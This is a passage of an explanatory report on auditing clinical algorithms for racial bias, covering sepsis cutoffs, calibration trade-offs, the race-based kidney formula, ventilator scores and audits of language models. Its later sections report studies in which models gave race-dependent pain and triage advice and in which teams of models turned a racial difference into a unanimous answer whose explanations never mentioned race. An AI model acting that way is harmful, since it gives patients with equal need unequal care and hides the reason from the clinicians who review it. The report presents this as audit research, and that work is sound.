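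| Get antibiotics within an hour | 27 | 39 |

The model has the same false-negative rate for both groups, but 73 infected Black patients and 61 infected White patients miss early treatment. Among patients who reach each step after the alert, the share lost at that step is about 10 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients. An auditor who tested only one of those steps could easily attribute the difference to chance. In a real hospital, the auditor would have to fill in the first row from recorded infections or from tests on a random sample.

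### The same scores under different rules

At the invented hospital, doctors missed more infections in Black patients, so the model learned scores that are too low. High-risk patients in both groups have a true risk of 30%. A model that can distinguish the groups gives high-risk White patients 24% and high-risk Black patients 18%, while one that cannot gives both 21%. The table shows how many of each group's 100 infections the hospital catches under different rules. When places are limited, they go to the patients with the highest scores, and a lottery breaks ties.

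| Rule | White patients, model with separate scores | Black patients, model with separate scores | White patients, model with one score | Black patients, model with one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 15% | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cutoff of 20% | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Cutoff of 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 places | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 400 places | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1,200 places | 100 | 60 | 80 | 80 |

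With separate scores and a 20% cutoff, the model flags 200 White patients and no Black patients. Lowering the cutoff to 15% removes the gap, although the scores are as wrong as before. If a fixed number of places go to the highest-scoring patients instead, White patients get all of the first 200, and the gap disappears at 400. It returns with more places, because the next 800 go to low-risk White patients, who score 4%, ahead of low-risk Black patients, who score 3%.

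A hospital's capacity also changes over the year. If it has 400 places in July and 200 in January, an audit that uses only summer data will find nothing wrong.

At a cutoff of 25%, neither model produces a gap between the groups, but the hospital misses all 200 infections. With correct scores of 30%, it would have caught 120 of them. The auditor therefore has to check how many cases the rule misses in each group as well as the gap between the groups.

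Ties need a check too. If 400 patients share a score of 21% and there are 200 places, a lottery splits the places about evenly. Software might instead rank tied patients by arrival time or by the date they joined the clinic, which could favour one group.

Real models produce a wider range of scores, so a gap usually grows or shrinks gradually as the cutoff moves. The auditor can still recalculate the table for several cutoffs and numbers of places above and below the current ones. If the gap is large only near the current cutoff, moving the cutoff is a quick way to reduce the harm while the developer fixes the label.

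### Where a cutoff should come from

Suppose a patient has a risk p of being infected. Treating an infected patient does an amount of good B, and treating an uninfected one does an amount of harm H. Treatment is worthwhile on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (H + B).

If missing an infection is four times as bad as giving unnecessary antibiotics, B is 4 when H is 1, and the cutoff is 1/5, or 20%. If it is nine times as bad, the cutoff is 10%.

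Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, describe both kinds of harm for sepsis alerts. They cite a study in which each hour of delay before effective treatment of septic shock was associated with an average drop in survival of about 7.6%. False alarms lead to unneeded antibiotics and blood tests, and can lead staff to ignore later alerts. Doctors and patients may weigh these harms differently, so the auditor should ask who compared them and whether anyone recorded the comparison.

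The formula works only if the score equals the true risk. At the invented hospital, treating the 200 high-risk Black patients would help 60 and needlessly treat 140. If one missed infection does as much harm as four needless treatments, the benefit equals 240 needless treatments, which outweighs the 140 given. The 20% cutoff leaves these patients untreated because their scores are too low. Doctors found 80% of infections in White patients and 60% in Black patients, so the same 20% score means a true risk of 25% for a White patient and 33% for a Black patient.

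When places are scarce, the number of places sets the cutoff, even if the costs would justify a lower one. If 400 patients score above 20% but a programme has only 200 places, the cutoff is in practice the 200th-highest score. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) tested 9,000 combinations of settings, including different weights for safety, efficiency and equity. In most of them, the capacity limit determined the cutoff and changing the weights made little difference. These were computer experiments, and a hospital with spare places would not face the same limit. But an auditor of a small programme should find out who decided its size, because at the invented hospital 200 more places would help infected Black patients more than any change to the weights.

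### One cutoff, group cutoffs or ranking by benefit

*One shared cutoff* treats patients with the same score alike, and staff can apply it without knowing a patient's race. It is usually the best rule if the scores are calibrated for every group against an outcome that does not depend on access to care, because then everyone above the cutoff stands to gain from treatment and everyone below it does not. It is also the easiest rule to defend under US law because it does not sort patients by race, though that defence is weaker if the score itself uses race. However, any errors in the scores carry over into decisions about care.

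*Group cutoffs* can correct for a known error. At the invented hospital, cutoffs of 16% for White patients and 12% for Black patients both correspond to a true risk of 20%, and together they flag all 400 high-risk patients. Raising the Black patients' scores and keeping one cutoff would have the same effect.

Roy and colleagues compared setting a separate cutoff for each group with recalibration, which adjusts each group's scores to match its recorded rates. They measured the gaps between groups in the share of cases caught and in the false alarm rate, and used the larger of the two. Separate cutoffs narrowed that gap in all 48 test runs, while recalibration narrowed it in only 19. The patients were all synthetic, but the result is still a useful warning that a hospital can calibrate its scores perfectly without making its error rates more equal.

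There are several objections to group cutoffs:

- They need recorded race for each patient, with all the gaps and errors described earlier.
- The hospital must know the true rates to choose them, which takes tests that do not depend on doctors' choices.
- They go out of date. If doctors began finding 80% of infections in Black patients and the developer retrained the model, the 12% cutoff would correspond to a true risk of 15%, and some Black patients would get unnecessary antibiotics.
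- US civil rights law forbids racial discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Two patients with the same score would get different care because of their race, so a patient could sue even if the hospital only wanted to correct an error. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions was not about medicine, but it gives such a patient an argument.

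If a hospital has enough test results to choose a separate cutoff for each group, it may also have enough to correct the scores. A model that learned the true 30% risk would flag both groups at a shared cutoff of 20%, and nobody would have to look up a patient's race.

Group cutoffs are more contentious when places are limited. The proofs in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) use the fact that, once the total number of places is fixed, the only choice left is how many go to each group, which determines each group's cutoff. A hospital that uses group cutoffs to fill 200 places is therefore setting racial quotas, even if it never writes them down. At the invented hospital, an even split would catch 60 infections, the same as giving every place to White patients, because both groups have the same true risk. If one group were at higher risk, an even split would catch fewer infections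 than giving that group more of the places.

Ranking by expected benefit drops the assumption that the patients at highest risk gain the most. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe the purpose of a score in a program with limited places as finding the patients who would benefit most. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) turns this into a calculation in which each patient has a cost and an expected benefit, and the program chooses whom to treat on a budget of 30% of what it would cost to treat everyone.

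Suppose a care programme has 600 hours of nurses' time. Phone support takes 2 hours per patient and lowers the chance of a hospital stay by 10 percentage points. Home visits take 6 hours and lower it by 15 points. Using all the hours for phone support would cover 300 patients and prevent 30 stays, while home visits would cover 100 patients and prevent 15. Ranking patients by benefit per hour would select only those who can manage with phone calls. If the patients who need home visits are more often Black, perhaps because they have no transport, the rule that prevents the most hospital stays would disproportionately exclude Black patients.

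The same paper deals with this by maximizing a formula that gives extra weight to the group that gains less. A hospital that defined those groups by race would face the same legal objection as with group cutoffs. Leaving race out would not remove every legal risk, because patients with disabilities may also need more hours. Measuring the benefit is the larger problem. The paper constructed it from patients' chronic conditions and avoidable medical costs, but a hospital would need to measure it by assigning places by lottery, as described earlier.

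### Which comparison suits which rule

Roy and colleagues choose the measure based on who acts on the score and which mistake does more harm. The table applies this to several decisions, including some from their work.

| Use of the score | Who suffers most from an error | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Infected patients without an alert | False-negative rate, with the same share of patients flagged |
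| Extra support after discharge, with few places | High-risk patients sent home without it | False-negative rate, and how ill patients just below the cutoff are |
| Double-booking of appointments | Patients who come and have to wait | False-positive rate |
| Predicted risk of death, used in talks with families | Patients whose risk looks higher than it is | Calibration among the highest scores |
| Ventilators in a crisis | Patients whose risk looks higher than it is | Actual deaths at each score |

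At the clinic where 30 of 100 Black patients and 20 of 100 White patients miss their appointments, a model might flag 40 Black patients, of whom 20 miss the appointment, and 25 White patients, of whom 12 do. If the clinic double-books everyone flagged, 20 of the 70 Black patients who come (29%) and 13 of the 80 White patients who come (16%) have to share a slot. Judged only by its false-negative rates, 33% for Black patients and 40% for White patients, the model would seem to work better for Black patients.

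*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a doctor and patient use a score to decide together, for example about a prostate biopsy, the main concern is whether it is equally accurate for all groups. The paper adds that a score used to distribute something scarce, such as organs, may do so unfairly even if it is accurate.

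Several rules can also use the same score, so one change to the score can help patients under one rule and harm them under another. Horsfall and colleagues collect estimates of what happens when lung-function equations stop using race. Black adults' eligibility for disability payments would roughly double, and White adults' would fall by a quarter. Black and Asian candidates would wait 4.3 days less for a lung transplant, and Hispanic and White candidates 1.1 days more. But more Black adults would fail the lung test for jobs such as firefighting. In a study that gave surgeons hypothetical cases, the share of Black patients referred for lung cancer surgery fell from 79% to 53%. Someone auditing a lung-function score would need a separate chart for each of these decisions.

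### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Suppose a different hospital has a perfectly calibrated model. As before, high-risk patients have a 30% risk of infection and low-risk patients 5%, but one group has twice as many high-risk patients as the other. The cutoff is 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 200 | 400 |
| Low-risk patients | 800 | 600 |
| Infections | 100 | 150 |
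| Missed infections | 40 (40%) | 30 (20%) |
| False alarms among uninfected patients | 140 of 900 (16%) | 280 of 850 (33%) |

The same score means the same risk in both groups, but the model misses twice as large a share of infections in group A as in group B, and its false alarm rate is twice as high in group B. These differences come from how many patients in each group are visibly ill, not from anyone's mistake.

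The hospital could equalize the false-negative rates at 40% by turning away 100 high-risk patients from group B, which would leave 30 more infections untreated. It could instead equalize them at 20% by flagging 400 low-risk patients from group A, which would catch 20 more infections but cause 380 more false alarms. That is 19 false alarms for each infection caught, and the hospital considers catching one infection worth only four. Either change would also leave the false-alarm rates unequal.

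The conflict follows from a formula that holds for any set of flags:

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group who are ill, v is the share of flagged patients who are ill, and m is the false-negative rate. In the example, v is 30% for both groups, but p is 10% for group A and 15% for group B. If two groups have the same v and m but different p, their false-positive rates must differ, unless every flagged patient is ill.

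An auditor therefore should not demand that a model pass both tests. If a flag leads to treatment that is worthwhile above a certain risk, calibration near the cutoff should come first, because forcing equal error rates means treating some patients for too little gain or refusing others who would benefit. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, a rule that required equal error rates found no more of the patients in need than random selection would have.

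### When a group difference does not show an unfair model

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) take this argument further by considering ideal models, which give every patient the true risk for their inputs. Even with unlimited and representative data, the usual measures would generally differ across groups for these models, because the groups themselves differ.

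Only one of the six kinds of difference between groups that they analyse guarantees equal error rates. In that case, the illness is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it, and the model leaves race out. But the model's scores are then not calibrated within each group.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to measure how much of a gap comes from differences between the patients. The auditor reweights the whole population until it resembles the group being audited, then compares the model's errors in the two. For the hospital above, a simpler version reweights only group A. If group A's high-risk patients count double and its low-risk patients count three quarters, it has the same mix as group B. The model then misses 30 of the weighted group's 150 infections, or 20%, the same rate as in group B, so the mix of patients explains the whole gap. If the model had missed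 35% of infections in group B, the mix would have left 15 percentage points unexplained.

The method has limits, some of which the researchers point out. A model that ignores race and predicts badly for everyone can pass, because the check compares groups and does not measure overall accuracy. The method also assumes that the labels are right, so at the invented hospital a check that reweights patients by score would pass the model with separate scores, as the usual calibration check did. The researchers tested their ideas on simulated data and on US census data about income and public insurance, so it is unclear how much of the gap in typical medical models those ideas would explain.

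If more Black patients arrive visibly ill because they could not see a doctor earlier, the model may be working properly, but the hospital still has a problem to solve. It is practical to check the label first, then reweight, and attribute only the remaining gap to the model.

### What doctors did with the scores in the 2019 study

Many hospitals rely on staff to correct a model's mistakes. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, tested whether staff did so in the care programme whose algorithm predicted cost. The programme's software automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of scores. For those above the 55th, it sent the primary care doctor information from the patient's records and insurance claims and asked whether the patient would benefit. Enrolment also depended on the patient's clinic, on continuous insurance and on not living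 in a nursing home.

About 1.3% of the sample enrolled, or roughly 1,300 of 100,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year). The lower cutoff covered about 45,000, so doctors had a lot of room to choose differently from the algorithm. The researchers compared the enrolled patients with simulated groups of the same size.

| How patients were chosen | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
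|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random within each score band, at the actual enrolment rate | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Sickest by prediction within each score band | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The second row shows the result if doctors had used only the score. The difference between 19.2% and 18.3% is about 12 Black patients out of 1,300, and it could be due to chance (p = 0.83). Choosing the sickest patients in each score band would have added about 100 Black patients. The enrolled patients were also no sicker than the random selection, so the doctors do not seem to have found the sickest patients of any race.

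The study does not establish why. Doctors may have trusted the score, had little time for each patient, or chosen people they expected to cooperate. Eligibility rules and refusals may also have kept out some patients whom doctors had rightly chosen. The simulations could not account for either, and the comparison covers only patients who enrolled. A hospital can learn more by recording each step, including whom doctors considered, whom they referred and who declined.

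The third row suggests that a hospital could easily improve a rule like this one by keeping the old score but also showing doctors a prediction of each patient's health, so that they could compare patients in the same band. Replacing the score would help slightly more, as the last row shows.

### The kidney formula and the transplant list

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The estimate, called eGFR, falls as the kidneys fail. From 1999, the standard formula raised the result for Black patients, at first by 21% and in a later version by 16%, on the theory that they had more muscle (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 2026). Laboratories usually reported two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else (HCPLive, *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant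 Access*, 2026).

In the US, patients can begin to collect waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20 or they start dialysis. Suppose a White patient and a Black patient both have a result of 18 before any adjustment. The 16% increase raises the Black patient's result to 20.9, so only the White patient qualifies. The increase changes who qualifies only if the unadjusted result is between about 17.2 and 20, and on any one day few patients are in that range. But most patients whose kidneys fail slowly pass through it. If a Black patient loses 2 points a year, the adjustment delays the start of his waiting time by about 1.4 years. An audit of a single day's results would therefore find a much smaller problem than an audit that followed patients for several years.

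In July 2022 the US transplant network banned the race-based formula within its system. From January 2023 it also required transplant programmes to identify Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the formula and apply to restore their lost waiting time. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) describes a study by Khazanchi and colleagues of 181,314 candidates. By June 2025, 21,119 had received extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. When the policy began, the transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings for Black candidates and by a statistically insignificant 0.6 for all others.

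A kidney that goes to one person cannot go to another, so the additional transplants for Black candidates could have meant fewer for everyone else. Other candidates outnumbered Black candidates by about 2.2 to 1. If every additional transplant had meant one fewer for the other candidates, their rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The study found no fall, but transplants increased overall during the period, which may have hidden a small loss. The study compared rates before and after the policy, so another change at the same time could also have contributed to the gain, though it would have had to affect mainly Black candidates.

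The correction gave extra time to fewer than one in three Black candidates, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Some of the others probably had no claim, because doctors discovered their disease only after their kidneys had failed. Khazanchi also suggested that some centres had fewer staff to search for old records. Obayemi and colleagues followed the process at the largest transplant centre in Illinois, where the network had identified 274 Black candidates for review.

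| What happened | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory result on file | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| No longer on the list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

The 109 gained 2.7 years on average. Almost half of the candidates still waiting missed out because the centre could not find a suitable old result. Some may never have had one, but others probably had tests at clinics, emergency departments or private laboratories whose records the centre could not see. The researchers suggest giving patients a guide who helps them request old results. Two other centres reported success rates of 26% and 54%, so a patient's chance of benefiting may depend heavily on where they are listed.

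Errors in recorded race could also exclude patients. Only candidates listed as Black or African American could receive extra time, so staff would not review a Black candidate whom a clerk had listed as White. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes a proposal to make programmes write down how they confirm each candidate's race, which sources they search for old results and how they tell patients the outcome. The committee behind the proposal decided not to require that patients confirm their recorded race, although that would have been the most direct check.

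The formula has also led to a proposed class action. Patients claim that the United Network for Organ Sharing, which has run the transplant network for the government, prolonged Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the adjustment. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports that the organisation has asked to be dropped from the case, arguing that its policy did not specify how hospitals should calculate the scores. Researchers wrote the formula, laboratories reported the results and the network set the cutoff of 20, so each could blame the others. An auditor's chart should name whoever controls each step.

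### Scores for rationing ventilators

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some US states planned to ration ventilators in a shortage by ranking patients on organ-failure scores. The best known, SOFA, gives up to four points for each of six systems, including the lungs, circulation and kidneys. A higher total means a higher risk of dying. Under these plans patients with low scores had priority, so overestimating a patient's risk lowered their chance of getting a ventilator, whereas in a sepsis alert it would bring extra attention.

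Tipton and colleagues found that such scores overestimated Black patients' risk of dying. An academic organisation raised the same concern in comments collected in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*.

Suppose patients with a 20% risk of dying have an average score of 7 if they are White and 9 if they are Black, and the plan puts everyone with a score of 8 or less in the first priority group. If there are enough ventilators for both priority groups, the scoring error harms no one. If there are only enough for the first, a White patient with the average score gets a ventilator and a Black patient with the average score does not, though both have the same chance of survival.

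Kidney disease may explain part of the error. SOFA gives points for high creatinine even if the patient has had it for years and manages it with dialysis, and Black Americans are more than three times as likely as White Americans to have kidney failure. A hospital could instead count only the rise in creatinine above the patient's usual level. That would require no information about race, but it would require old laboratory results, which many kidney patients in Illinois did not have on file.

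The hospital could also use wider priority groups and draw lots within them. If the first group included every score up to 11, patients with scores of 7 and 9 would have the same chance of a ventilator. But the plan would save fewer lives if the score predicts survival well. Subtracting points from Black patients' scores would be more precise on average, but staff would need to know each patient's race in an emergency, and the hospital would face the legal objection to group cutoffs.

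The rule may also decide who keeps a ventilator. *Introducing the Team Card* notes that prediction models informed decisions during the pandemic about whether to continue ventilation, so the auditor should count the patients of each race who would lose a ventilator at a later review. The auditor should test the scores against deaths from a period without rationing. Patients who do not get a ventilator are more likely to die, so if a score had given Black patients the lowest priority, their deaths would make its predictions look accurate.

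## Audit language models, which have no written label or rule

A language model is a program that writes text in response to a request, or prompt. It can draft notes for clinicians, suggest how urgently a patient needs care, or advise on treatment. About 30% of physician practices use AI scribes, which record a visit and draft the note, according to a 2025 commentary described in Columbia Nursing's *Health Care's Rush to AI Scribes Risks Patient Safety, Researchers Warn*.

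Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. Neither step requires a clinical outcome, so the auditor has no label to compare with the goal and has to write down what a good answer would be, such as the triage level an experienced nurse would choose. There is usually no written cutoff for calling a patient urgent either. That decision depends on the wording of the prompt and the model's version and settings, so the auditor should record all of these and repeat the audit when any of them changes.

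A language model's training text can contain racial bias and gaps. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study in which half of a sample of White medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. A model trained on text by such doctors could learn to do the same, and two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, recommended different pain treatment depending on a patient's race and gender. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) notes that the variety of English many Black Americans speak is also rare in training text, and *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models understand prompts in it less well.

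Unequal data can also enter through the patient's own note, if staff or software recorded less about some patients or described them differently.

### Identical cases with one word changed

The usual audit tests whether a patient's race changes the model's advice when everything else stays the same.

1. Collect a set of cases and remove anything that gives away the answer.
2. Make copies of each case that differ in one detail, such as "a 47-year-old White man" and "a 47-year-old Black man", or two names. Include a copy without race, to see whether "Black" raises the urgency or "White" lowers it.
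3. Run every copy several times with the hospital's own prompt and settings.
4. Compare the advice case by case. Count how often it differs and which group gets more care when it does.

An audit can miss bias if its test cases contain the answer. In a pilot by Young and Matthews, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and four models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. An audit with those cases would have found no racial gap because the models were mostly copying the rating instead of assessing pain.

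Auditors need to run each prompt more than once because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose its triage level differs in 8 of every 100 pairs of identical prompts, and in 9 of 100 pairs where one copy describes a Black patient and the other a White patient. Race has then hardly changed how often the answer varies. But if the Black patient's triage level is the more urgent one in 8 of those 9 pairs, race probably does affect the answer, because random differences should make each patient's level the more urgent one about equally often.

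Running a model more times does not make up for testing it on too few cases. With only six cases, the paired test that Young and Matthews used cannot give a p-value below 2/64, or about 0.03, however often the model answers. Even that value would not be significant after correcting for comparisons with seven other groups.

Changing only the race or name in a note isolates the effect of that word, which ordinary patient records cannot do. This audit cannot show which of two different answers is right, and it misses any bias that comes from differences between real notes. Suppose a model rates a heart attack as urgent only if the note mentions chest pain, and staff left chest pain out of the notes for 20 of 100 Black patients and 10 of 100 White patients with heart attacks. The model misses twice as many heart attacks among the Black patients, yet changing the race in any of the notes does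 not change its rating.

The right advice sometimes differs by race. Sickle cell disease is more common among Black Americans, so a doctor may reasonably suspect it sooner in a Black patient with unexplained bone pain. Clinicians should mark such cases before the audit starts, so that nobody decides afterwards which differences to excuse.

### Pain treatment

Doctors in the US give Black patients less pain treatment than White patients. In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested whether language models do the same. They first gave six invented cases of acute pain to four models that hospitals can run on their own computers. They then tested 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, in 24 configurations, counting different settings of the same model. Of those configurations, 17 also answered 50 cases written by a clinician.

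Each case had eight versions, for men and women of four races. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name, such as Jamal Washington, though pronouns still showed the sex in the clinician's cases. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. The researchers compared each answer with the answer for the White man in the same case.

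None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the whole study. On the clinician's cases, the largest gap in pain ratings was 0.17 points, and the data ruled out gaps larger than about a quarter of a point. The opioid result was less certain, since gaps of up to 16 percentage points remained possible. Nine of the 17 configurations offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room to offer one more often to any other group. The clinician's reference answer was to offer an opioid in all 50 cases, so the cases could not show whether a model would wrongly give opioids to one group more than another.

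Within individual configurations, six differences were significant, and all six favoured Black patients. The largest in practical terms came from DeepSeek with reasoning mode on, which offered an opioid to White men in 84% of answers and to Black men in 94%. When the prompt stated race, 15 of the 17 configurations gave Black patients higher pain ratings, but the median difference was only 0.03 points. When only names signalled race, 12 of the 17 gave Black patients higher ratings.

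An audit needs several names for each group, because a name suggests age and class as well as race, and a single name could produce a false finding. The model gemma3 seemed to rate White men's pain lower than every other group's, but most of the gap came from one of the two names used for White men. Ratings for Greg Baker averaged 0.13 points below those of the other groups, while the gap for Todd Walsh was 0.01 points.

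The choice of model affected the recommended opioid dose far more than the patient's race did. For the same White man, one model recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%. Running one model through a different service, at a different numerical precision, raised how often it recommended the high dose by about 25 percentage points. A hospital therefore cannot rely on an audit that ran the same model under other settings.

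The researchers wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first part's results, and a company they own paid for the work. The design is still stronger than most, because it measured random variation and used enough comparisons to limit how large any gap in pain ratings could be. But the models gave short answers to short, tidy cases, so the study is only weak evidence about long notes.

### Teams of models

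Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before answering, expecting the group to correct individual mistakes. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether this also corrects racial gaps, using 120 real emergency cases and five models. Each team had five copies of one model. The copies answered separately, then revised their answers over two rounds after receiving answers from other copies, and a final step combined them. The researchers tried sharing answers among all the copies, around a ring, along a chain, and through a hub that passed them on.

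The main outcome was the triage level, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Each of the 20 combinations of model and arrangement ran three times on all 120 cases, for a total of 60 runs. The Black versions had a more urgent average level than the White versions in 57 runs, and the averages were equal in the other three.

The 57 are whole runs, and within a run most patients got the same level in both versions. For example, the model Qwen3 produced 360 pairs of answers when every copy received all the others' answers. The Black version was more urgent in 23 pairs, the White version in 6, and the other 331 pairs were the same. The average gap was 17/360, or about 0.05 of a level. Across the 20 combinations, the average gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.07.

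The 60 runs are also not independent, since they used the same 120 cases and five models. The researchers report no significance tests and rely on the consistent direction of the results. That consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation for these cases, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be with other patients.

An accuracy audit would have missed the gap. On the 60 cases with a recorded triage level, the teams were off by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, and this average error differed by at most 0.044 between the Black and White versions. Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed it either. In an extra test, the copies wrote 1,983 explanations in cases where the two versions got different final levels, and none mentioned race.

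Wang and colleagues call it "laundering" when discussion makes a racial difference look like a considered judgement. In one case, a 47-year-old man had a fever two days after a procedure. All five copies gave the White version of his record level 3. Three copies gave the Black version level 2 and two gave it level 3, but after one round of discussion all five chose level 2. Someone who checked either record alone would have seen a unanimous and reasonable decision.

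### Why checking each model is not enough

Testing each model alone with changed descriptors would have revealed the direction of the racial gap, because all five favoured the Black versions before any discussion, but it would not have predicted the size of the gap in a team. In the chain, Qwen3's gap grew from 0.033 to 0.064, while Mistral's shrank from 0.086 to 0.053. Overall, the gap grew in 12 combinations, shrank in 7 and stayed the same in one.

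The paper also reports a gap that appeared only during discussion. When Qwen3 worked through a hub, the gap between the sexes in scan recommendations changed in ten cases during the first round, and in all ten it shifted towards men. Neither the separate answers nor the final triage decisions showed a gap. Ten cases are weak evidence, but an auditor can easily save the answers from every round and check them too.

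Wang and colleagues tried several remedies.

| Change | Effect on the gap between Black and White versions |
|---|---|
| Tell the final step to ignore race | Moved by 0.02 or less, in either direction |
| Remove race from the text for the final step | Moved by 0.02 or less, in either direction |
| Warn every copy about bias | Grew in 17 of 20 combinations |
| Remove race from the text for every copy | None, because the versions become identical |
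| Average the decisions for the different versions | None, because every version gets the same average |
| Give each copy a different version | Fell by 67% to 94% when all copies shared answers, but grew in the chain for three of five models |

Changes to the final step failed because the earlier triage levels already contained the difference. The researchers prefer the last remedy, but removing race from every copy was simpler and no less accurate. The experiment changed only the stated race, so neither result shows what would happen if a note revealed race in other ways, such as through an address. Inputs to prediction models can reveal race in these ways.

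### Is a shift in favour of Black patients "bias"?

Wang and colleagues call the shift a harm. Emergency staff have limited time, so giving one patient higher priority lowers another's, and needless tests and admissions carry risks. The copies describe the same illness, so assigning them different triage levels gives patients with equal need unequal care, which is bias whichever group gains.

The audit cannot show whether this shift makes up for the worse care that Black patients get elsewhere. Suppose 20 of 100 seriously ill Black patients have notes that understate their urgency, compared with 10 of 100 White patients. If the word "Black" raises the urgency level of five of those 20, it closes half the gap. If it raises the level of five patients whose level was already right, it closes none of the gap and lengthens the queue. A hospital can find out which happens only by comparing the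 model's levels with what later happened to real patients.

The triage results complicate the picture further. All five models rated patients as less urgent than the recorded level more often than they rated them as more urgent. For four of the five, the Black versions were therefore slightly closer to the recorded level than the White versions. Lowering the Black patients' urgency to match would close the gap and make triage worse. It would be better to correct the model's tendency to underrate everyone. (Nurses set the recorded levels, so these may contain bias too.)

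Both audits found small shifts, mostly in favour of Black patients, but their conclusions differ in emphasis. Young and Matthews stress that the shifts were tiny and mostly not significant, while Wang and colleagues stress that they nearly always went in the same direction. Young and Matthews suggest, but did not test, that training may have taught models to take extra care when a prompt states a patient's race. If so, the shift could disappear when the note gives only a name, and a new version of the model could reverse it.

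### Unequal notes

Real notes differ in ways that these audits hold constant. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI documentation, reports that doctors' own notes are more likely to describe minority patients in stigmatizing terms. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a single stigmatizing sentence moved models towards less aggressive treatment. In another, a history of psychiatric illness, homelessness or drug use led to harmful changes in triage order, while race, language and insurance did not. A model whose output doesn't change when the word "Black" is added could therefore still recommend less care for Black patients if their notes contain more stigmatizing language.

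AI scribes do not necessarily make stigmatizing language in clinical notes worse. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions clinicians signed. They searched for 251 terms and found at least one in 21.4% of drafts and 24.0% of final versions, so clinicians added more than they removed. But the list was broad. "Control" alone made up about a third of all matches in the drafts, and it often refers to something harmless, such as blood sugar control. Terms such as "poor historian" and "unreliable", which clinicians tended to add, are more worrying but much rarer. An auditor should use a shorter list and count the terms separately for each racial group.

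### Unequal transcripts

An AI scribe first turns speech into text, usually with speech recognition software. The standard measure of its mistakes is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) / words actually spoken

If a patient says ten words and the transcription software gets one wrong and drops two, the word error rate is 30%. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) measured this rate in recordings of nurses' home visits in New York City.

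| Software | Median error rate, Black patients | Median error rate, White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general version | 50% | 33% |
| Amazon, medical version | 54% | 37% |
| Whisper (OpenAI) | 75% | 72% |

The gaps were statistically significant for both Amazon versions but not for Whisper. The 860 utterances came from only five Black and five White patients, so one or two people who were hard to understand could have produced much of the difference. Error rates were high for everyone, partly because the software did badly on very short replies. The researchers cite other evidence of a gap in the same direction, including a study in which commercial systems made nearly twice as many errors for African American speakers.

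Many of these errors never reach the note, because the language model that writes it can often work out the meaning from context or leave out small talk. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found an average of 13.9 transcript errors per note, of which about a fifth, or nearly three, carried over. *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* (Draper, Leake and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated visits, a patient's accent did not significantly change the total number of errors in the final summaries, though one kind of speech impairment greatly reduced accuracy. Most of the errors were omissions, which a doctor checking the note can easily overlook.

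An audit should also include conversations that are hard to transcribe. TechTarget reports a study in which AI scribes were less consistent than clinicians when patients were not native English speakers or wore masks, or when there was background noise. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that AI scribes copied interpreters' mistakes into the notes from simulated visits in English and Spanish. Some newer models respond directly to a recording without using a transcript. *MedVoiceBias* (2025) warns that a patient's voice can then affect the medical advice, so those models need tests with different voices reading the same words.

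A doctor's signature is a weak safeguard if the errors are common. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 565 notes from three commercial scribes. Even after excluding invented names and dates, which a patient's record would have supplied, they found at least one important error in 24.8% of the notes. Two AI models did the final checking, and the researchers caution that the rate depends on how errors are counted.

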